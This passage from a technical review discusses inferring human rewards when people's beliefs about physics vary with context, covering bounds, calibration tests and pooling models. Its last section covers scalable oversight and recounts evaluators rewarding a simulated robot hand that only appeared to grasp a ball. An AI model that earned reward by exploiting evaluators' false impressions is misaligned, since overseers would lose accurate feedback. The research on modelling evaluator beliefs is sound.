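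This bound applies to the falling ball if the goal can be any point on the floor. With release noise of 0.25 metres, c is 1/0.25² = 16. Confusing the two beliefs shifts the expected release by 1 metre, so D is 1²/(2 × 0.25²) = 8. The bound is therefore 2/16 × 8 = 1 square metre, so the inferred goal can be off by at most 1 metre, which is exactly the observer's error. If the observer were wrong by only 5 centimetres about how far the person expects the ball to travel, the bound would also be 5 centimetres. The theorem therefore guarantees a small error when the observer gets a parameter slightly wrong, but not when the person switches to another law.

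The paper also covers false dynamics beliefs directly. For a task with a finite number of states and actions, D is at most:

2 × |A| × R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ

|A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Δ compares the next-state probabilities that the person believes in with those the observer assumes, and adds up the differences for the state and action where they disagree most. If the person thinks there is a 25% chance of slipping and the observer assumes they think it is 30%, Δ is 0.1. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on D is 100, far above the value of 8 that was enough to confuse the two bins. For motion without randomness, Δ is 2 whenever the two predictions differ at all, whether by one square or by the length of the room. The formula guarantees that the error vanishes as the observer's estimate of the belief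 becomes perfect, but it may not give a useful limit before then.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. An observer with unlimited data must be certain to find a reward equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies in the same order. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many standard models of behaviour fail this test if the observer is wrong about the dynamics, however slightly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports a similar result for the discount factor. It applies to any model that predicts the same behaviour with or without a bonus that a person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it.

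A small error in someone's belief can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person thinks a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time. Heads is worth 1,000 points to them and tails is worth −1,000, so they value the bet at 0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20 points and choose it over a certain 10 points. An observer who assumes the person knows the coin is fair will conclude that the two outcomes are worth more than 10 points on average, when the true average is zero. A helper who relied on this conclusion would keep choosing the bet for the person, who would be better off with the 10 points.

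The error is large because the stakes are large, which also explains why the pessimistic theorems don't contradict the encouraging one. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's bound grows with the largest possible reward. They also assume that behaviour is enough to identify a single reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow for all the rewards that would produce the same behaviour.

An observer can get some protection by considering fewer possible rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses such restrictions, for example allowing only rewards for a single transition between states. It cautions that this is legitimate only if the true reward is one of those allowed, and that some models may remain fragile even then. In the example with two bins, the restriction works for small errors. If the person expects the ball to travel 1 metre and the observer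 thinks they expect 0.9 metres, the inferred target is 3.9 metres and the observer still picks the right bin. Only an error of more than half a metre changes the answer, but switching from one law to the other causes an error of a full metre.

Other guarantees about transfer concern changes in the real dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers a reward from a person's behaviour under several sets of dynamics, and its main results assume that the person plans optimally under each one. An extension allows for imperfect behaviour, but adds an error proportional to how far the person falls short of the best policy. This error could be large if the person has a false belief about the dynamics.

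All these results take the mismatch between the person and the observer's model as given, so none of them predicts how large it will be after a change of context. The bounds also assume that the belief and the reward are separate. That assumption fails if people's plans leave out objects that don't matter to their goal.

### Has the belief changed, or is something else wrong?

A calibrated estimate can fail in the target task even if context doesn't affect the person's beliefs. The person may have learned something since calibration, or the observer may have misunderstood how they plan.

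Learning can look like context dependence. Suppose the observer calibrates on ten drops at a marked target. The person starts with the straight-down belief, sees the first five balls land a metre past the target, and uses Newtonian physics for the other five. The observer estimates k as 0.5, although the person will use 1 on later drops. The observer would get the same estimate from someone who used each belief for half of the drops because the display changed.

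People may well learn whenever they can see the results of their actions, as they can with most machines. Learning may have been slow in Lunar Lander. The players had only 9 to 18 practice games, and after playing without help they gave an average rating of 3.08 out of 7 to the statement that they had improved over time. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan simulated pilots at different stages of learning the game. As with their other simulated biases, the error in the inferred reward was small when the pilot's behaviour was close to what the observer expected.

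But learning can't explain some of the clearest differences between tasks. The San Diego students did worst at drawing, although they did it last. The Michigan students who were right about water and wrong about a ball answered both questions in one sitting, without seeing what the water or the ball would do.

A wrong model of planning is harder to rule out. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated observers who know what kind of irrationality a person has with observers who always assume that the person is noisily rational. Using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationalities themselves changed it. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward at the bottom of a grid because they don't consider the one at the top. An observer who assumes noisy rationality thinks they considered both, and concludes that the bottom reward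 can't be much smaller than the top one. Someone who planned perfectly but wrongly believed that a wall blocked the way to the top might take the same path.

Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that people plan nearly optimally given what they believe, so an observer using it can mistake other problems for a false belief. Suppose the person controlling the carrier understands Newtonian physics but always lets go half a second late. In calibration they aim for the bin at 3 metres and mean to let go at 2 metres, but let go at 3. The observer concludes that they have the straight-down belief. At first the observer still infers the right goal. When the person aims for the 4-metre bin, they let go at 4 metres, as someone with the straight-down belief would.

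The mistake shows up when the physics changes. If the carrier is 5 metres high, the ball falls for a full second and travels 2 metres forward. The person aims for the 4-metre bin and plans to release the ball at 2 metres, but releases it late, at 3 metres. The observer, who still assumes the person believes the ball falls straight down, infers that they were aiming for the 3-metre bin. The person's belief and delay are the same at both heights, although the belief appears to have changed.

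Something like this may have happened in Lunar Lander, where the program that used the estimated belief reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. Players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. A slower craft would also help someone who understood the physics but couldn't react fast enough, so the program's success shows that the estimate was useful but doesn't prove that the players believed it. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified model because the full one is too demanding.

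Context dependence is therefore a well-supported reason for calibration to fail, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one. The pendulum study compared the same people on different tasks and found large differences, but it didn't measure how those differences would affect an inferred reward. *Human irrationality* measured errors in inferred rewards, but only in simulations, and it compared models of planning.

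The most likely cause of failure probably depends on what changes between calibration and the target task. If the observer calibrates on drawings or a questionnaire and then watches the person act, a different belief is the first thing to suspect. If the person keeps using the same controls and can see the results, it is more likely that they have learned. If the target task requires longer plans or faster reactions than calibration did, the observer's model of planning may be wrong.

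### The missing test with people

None of these papers reports a direct test of calibration transfer in people. That would require estimating someone's belief in one context, using it to infer their reward in another, and comparing the result with what they really wanted. Reddy and colleagues checked inferred rewards only for simulated users. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used data from people, but they combined the games of ten Lunar Lander players into a single policy. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the observer's model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy. Because the model and the inference concerned the same game, this shows the value of a good model of how people play that game, but not whether the model would still be good after a change of task.

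The puck experiment described earlier comes closer in one respect, because the same people did both tasks. But the researchers told them where to aim, so there was no unknown reward to infer. A direct test could use the two bins. The experimenter would assign each person a bin, ask them about falling balls and record where they let go of the ball. An observer who didn't know the assignments would infer each person's bin twice, once using their answers and once assuming correct physics. Comparing both sets of inferences with the assignments would show whether calibration had helped.

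## How can a method detect or represent beliefs that depend on context?

An observer can check whether a person's beliefs carry over between calibration tasks, and can use a model that lets the beliefs vary. They can't directly check whether a belief has carried over to a target task, because that requires knowing the task's reward.

### Leaving one context out

Suppose a person drops balls at known targets in five contexts with different displays, controls or stakes. The observer fits one belief to four of the contexts and uses it to predict the releases in the fifth. They then compare these predictions with those of a belief fitted in the fifth context itself, and repeat the test with each context left out in turn. If B₋c is the belief fitted everywhere except context c, and B_c is the belief fitted there, the loss from borrowing is:

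loss(c) = average of [log π(a|s; R_c, B_c) − log π(a|s; R_c, B₋c)]

R_c is the known reward. The average should cover only actions that the observer held out when fitting B_c, such as every second release, because a belief usually fits the data used to infer it better than new data.

In the two-bin example, the carrier's ball travels 1 metre forward, and releases vary by about 25 centimetres. If the person expects 1 metre in the other contexts but only 30 centimetres in the left-out context, the loss is 0.7²/(2 × 0.25²), or about 3.9. Each release is then typically about 50 times as likely under the belief for that context as under the belief from the others. If the two expectations differ by only 10 centimetres, the loss is 0.08, and the difference hardly matters when the bins are a metre apart. The observer should therefore also treat the goal in the left-out context as unknown, infer it,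 and count how often the inference is right.

The tasks an observer leaves out of calibration determine what kind of generalization the test measures. *ConTraIRL* (2026) tests a method for learning rewards in a simulation where a robot feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar. The three goals and ten pillar positions make 30 combinations. The robot trains on some combinations and is tested on the rest, but every goal and every pillar position appears somewhere in training. An equivalent test for beliefs would calibrate on two tasks, one with a mouse and a still display and the other with a joystick and a moving display, then test the mouse with the moving display. If the target task will have a display the person has never used, the observer needs a harder test that leaves every task with one of the displays out of calibration.

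Passing the test shows that one belief predicts behaviour about as well as separate beliefs in the contexts tested. This is evidence about the target task only if that task resembles those contexts. Five contexts are also a small sample. Even if beliefs failed to carry over to 45% of similar contexts, all five would pass about one time in 20.

Some passes are also uninformative. Someone who stands still to drop a ball will pass whatever they believe about moving carriers, so the observer should check that a person with a wrong belief would have failed. A person who always lets go half a second late will pass if the carrier is at the same height every time. If people leave objects that don't matter to their goal out of their mental models, the unknown goal could also change the belief.

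The cause of a failure can't be identified from the failure alone. Repeating the first context at the end helps, because a person who has learned something in between will behave differently the second time.

### Partial pooling

When beliefs vary between contexts, the observer doesn't have to choose between one shared belief and a separate one for each context. Statisticians use a compromise called partial pooling. Let b_c be how far the person expects the ball to travel forward in context c:

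b_c = μ + u_c, where u_c ~ Normal(0, τ²)

μ is the person's average expectation and u_c is the deviation in context c. The standard deviation τ measures how much the belief varies between contexts. If τ is zero, belief sharing holds. If τ is large, knowing the belief in one context says little about the next.

Suppose the observer has C contexts with n releases in each, and releases vary with standard deviation σ. If τ and σ are known, the uncertainty about the belief in a new context is:

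variance = τ² + (τ² + σ²/n)/C

Take four contexts with ten releases each, a σ of 25 centimetres and an average expectation of 1 metre. The person then releases a ball at 3 metres in a new context, and the observer considers the bins at 3 and 4 metres equally likely beforehand:

| τ | Expected travel in the new context (95% range) | Probability of the 4-metre bin |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 metre ± 8 cm | Over 99.9% |
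| **10 cm** | 1 metre ± 23 cm | 99.9% |
| **30 cm** | 1 metre ± 66 cm | 94% |
| **50 cm** | 1 metre ± 110 cm | 79% |
| **1 metre** | 1 metre ± 219 cm | 59% |

More data from the old contexts barely improves the prediction. When τ is 30 centimetres, collecting 100 releases in each old context instead of ten reduces its standard deviation from 33.8 to 33.6 centimetres. A single drop at a known target in the new context reduces it to 20 centimetres.

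The observer also has to estimate τ, which takes many contexts. If beliefs in four contexts have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, τ could plausibly be anywhere from 17 centimetres to 1.1 metres. With 20 contexts, the range narrows to between 23 and 44 centimetres. The observer could instead estimate τ from other people who have done many tasks, but that assumes this person's beliefs vary about as much as theirs.

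Partial pooling suits people who keep the same law but change a parameter. The noisy-Newton account predicts such changes, and the joystick study found one when people steered in the dark. Partial pooling is a poor model of someone who switches between laws, because an average of two laws may match neither.

### A mixture of laws

For people who switch, the observer can list a few candidate laws and let cues set the probability of each:

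π(a|s,z) = Σ w_j(z) × π(a|s; R, B_j)

B_j is candidate law j, z describes the cues, and w_j(z) is the probability that the person uses law j when they see those cues.

Suppose a person uses Newtonian physics on 20% of trials when answering questions about a still picture, 40% when answering about a moving display, and 65% when acting on a still one. An observer wants to predict how often the person will use it when acting on a moving display. If each cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the predicted rate is 83%. After a release at 3 metres, the observer would give the 4-metre bin a probability of about 83%.

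The effects of cues may not simply add up. Seeing the pendulum move made people's drawings better at one point of its swing and worse at another. The observer therefore needs repeated trials with different combinations of cues, in tasks where the laws predict different actions.

This model fits the view that intuitive physics consists of separate pieces of knowledge, and the view that old and new beliefs coexist in people who have studied physics. It assumes that people act on one law at a time. In the theory of contextual inference in motor control, people instead respond with a weighted average of several stored models. The observer can distinguish the two by looking at individual releases, which form two clusters if people switch between laws and a single cluster that moves as the cues change if they average.

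### Shared knowledge and changing strategies

People may also know the same physics everywhere but use it differently. A strategy model represents this as:

π(a|s,c) = Σ p(m|s,c) × π_m(a|s; R, K, σ_c)

K is the person's knowledge, which stays the same. The strategy m could be a full simulation, a simulation that leaves out some objects, or a shortcut. The noise σ_c varies with the context.

Two sets of experiments support this model: the balance-beam experiments, in which people combined rules with simulation, and the maze experiments, in which they planned with only some of the obstacles. If the observer can estimate how much effort each strategy takes, the model can also predict behaviour at untested stakes. This requires a lot of data, because the observer has to vary the stakes, the required precision, the time limit and the view separately, and record graded responses. Memory tests can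 help show which objects a person included.

One published method has a similar formula for how far ahead people plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, use:

π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) × π^h(a|s)

Each policy π^h adds up rewards over the next h steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. All the policies share one reward, and p(h|s) sets their weights in each state. The researchers fitted the model to 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway, then predicted actions in episodes they had held back:

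| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard method, planning without a depth limit** | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| **Weights fixed within each episode** | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| **Weights that vary with the state** | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| **Copying actions without inferring a reward** | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing the depth to vary within an episode improved the predictions. But copying people's actions, which doesn't involve inferring a reward, gave the best predictions, so accurate predictions don't prove that the inferred reward is right. The new episodes came from the same two tasks, with different maps or traffic, so they didn't test how well the method works in a context left out of training.

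The results give some reason to doubt that the weights would carry over to another task. When a vehicle was near, the model gave more weight to short planning in the crossing task and to longer planning on the highway. This comparison is loose because the tasks had different participants and ranges of planning depth, and the highway estimates varied considerably between training runs.

The method doesn't assume that people always plan equally far ahead, but it still assumes that the rule linking state to planning depth stays the same. It also cannot represent false beliefs about how cars move, because it trains its policies in the real simulator. A pedestrian who waits because they overestimate a car's speed could look like one who plans a different distance ahead.

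All three kinds of model can fit calibration data well. The observer can compare them by how well they predict each left-out context.

### Designing the calibration

Based on the numbers for partial pooling, calibration should probably be done in conditions as close to the target task as possible. For example, before watching an operator choose their own jobs on a machine, an observer could assign a few jobs on the same machine, with the same controls, display and stakes. Matching the stakes matters because people may think carefully about an object when a mistake would be serious and overlook it otherwise.

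However, the calibration goals should vary enough that together they give the person a reason to think about every object that might matter in the target task. If someone only walks north, their behavior doesn't show whether they would plan around a wall to the east.

Varying the physics can help too. For example, changing the carrier's height separates people who let go late from people who hold the straight-down belief. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose such variations. An object's mass or friction is easy to change in a laboratory, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, so the method selects the dynamics that will narrow down the reward with the fewest demonstrations. An observer could similarly separate beliefs by picking the height at which the candidate beliefs' predicted releases differ most.

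### Reporting every reward that fits

If several beliefs remain plausible, the observer can report all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do something similar for several imperfect demonstrators with the same goal. For each demonstrator, they find every reward under which the behaviour is within a stated amount of optimal, then keep only the rewards that fit all the demonstrators. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it, and the true reward stays in it as long as no stated amount is smaller than that demonstrator's actual shortfall.

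They assume that the dynamics are the same throughout, but the idea extends naturally to uncertain beliefs:

possible rewards = ∩ᵢ ∪_B Rᵢ(B)

Rᵢ(B) is the set of rewards that explain the person's behaviour in task i if they hold belief B. Because the person might hold any of several beliefs, the observer takes the union of these sets across beliefs for each task, then keeps only the rewards that are in every task's union.

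For example, suppose a person in the two-bin example drops two balls at the same bin, the second from 5 metres up, so that it travels 2 metres forward:

| Height of carrier | Release | Goal if straight-down | Goal if Newtonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.25 metres** | 3 metres | 3 metres | 4 metres |
| **5 metres** | 2 metres | 2 metres | 4 metres |

Only the 4-metre bin fits both drops. The observer didn't have to assume that the person used the same belief twice. If the person had switched to the straight-down belief for the second drop, they would have let go at 4 metres. That release fits a goal of 4 or 6 metres, and the observer would still infer the 4-metre bin from the two drops together. This inference works when the person notices the change in height and their releases are fairly precise.

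The set can also show that the list of beliefs is incomplete. A Newtonian who aims for the 4-metre bin but always lets go half a second late would release at 4 metres and then at 3. The only goal that fits both releases is 5 metres, where there is no bin.

Reporting a set of rewards is most useful when someone plans to act on the result. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out that rewards fitting the same behaviour can make different actions best in a new environment. A helper with the whole set can act when the same action is best under every reward, and ask otherwise.

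*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing what to ask a user about unstated goals. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects any route to cross the river and pass through the city centre. They may want to see those places but not say so, because they think they will see them anyway. The method takes a set of possible beliefs about the city and lists the places that the tourist would consider unavoidable under each one. If one route can include them all, no questions are needed. Otherwise, the method selects questions to minimise the expected cost of asking.

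This assumes that the true belief is somewhere in the set, instead of assuming one stable belief. The questions are also less likely to change the belief than questions about physics, because the tourist only has to say whether they want to visit a place.

### Learning the reward directly

With enough labelled examples, an observer might not need to model beliefs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on behaviour from tasks with known rewards. The network takes in a set of demonstrations and predicts the reward of any state. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.

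The method worked even when the behaviour was a poor guide to the goal. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal, never picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward.

The standard training set had 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, or 128,000 in total. For a simpler reaching task, training on 80 tasks still gave a score of 81%, compared with 93% for the full set. All the demonstrators were computer programs with scripted mistakes, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles human beliefs that change.

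Under certain technical conditions, the method provably approaches the best possible inference as the amount of data grows. The behaviour must come from the same distribution in training and in use, although nobody needs to know what that distribution is. The method can therefore handle a person whose beliefs differ between contexts, as long as those contexts appear in the same proportions in training as in use.

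This assumes that the mix of behaviour is stable, rather than the belief. Suppose 30% of the people in the training data use Newtonian physics and the rest use the straight-down belief. After a release at 3 metres, the network learns to give the 3-metre bin 70% of the reward. If a new display leads 90% of people to use Newtonian physics, the network will still favour the 3-metre bin and will be right only 10% of the time. The observer could give the network information about the display, but would still need labelled examples from the new display.

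### Beliefs about what an AI has done

Beliefs also matter when people judge behaviour instead of producing it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider people who rate an AI system's behaviour so that it can learn what they value. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour.

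Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Each feature i has a value R_i to the evaluator. The true value of the behaviour and the evaluator's feedback are then:

true value = Σ λ_i × R_i

feedback = Σ ε_i × R_i

λ_i is how strongly the feature is really present, and ε_i is how strongly the evaluator believes it is. An observer who knows what the evaluator believes about each video can work out the values from the feedback and apply them to what really happened.

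Suppose every video shows the hand from the front, so evaluators always think it has grasped the ball. Their feedback reveals how much they value grasping but not how much they value a hand that only hovers. Feedback on one video from the side, where they can see the gap, supplies the missing value. More generally, feedback is enough to infer what evaluators value if the features they believe they see across all the videos cover every combination that can really occur.

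The observer doesn't need an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model also works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if the feedback still fits only one set of values. A broader model can make the second condition harder to meet. In one of their examples, an evaluator looks from below at a hand pressing a button and can't tell some positions from their mirror images. The observer can recover the values if the model requires mirror-image positions to have equal values. If the model lets them differ, the observer can't, because a bonus for one position and an equal penalty for the other cancel out in the feedback.

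This framework can represent beliefs that vary with context if the description of each video includes the display and the wording of the question. But someone still has to specify what evaluators believe for each combination of video, display and wording, so the stability assumption becomes part of that specification. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply it, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this part of their proposal speculative and haven't tested it. If evaluators' beliefs depend on the display, the model would have to reproduce the display's effect on their judgments, and checking this would require collecting human judgments on videos where the truth is known.
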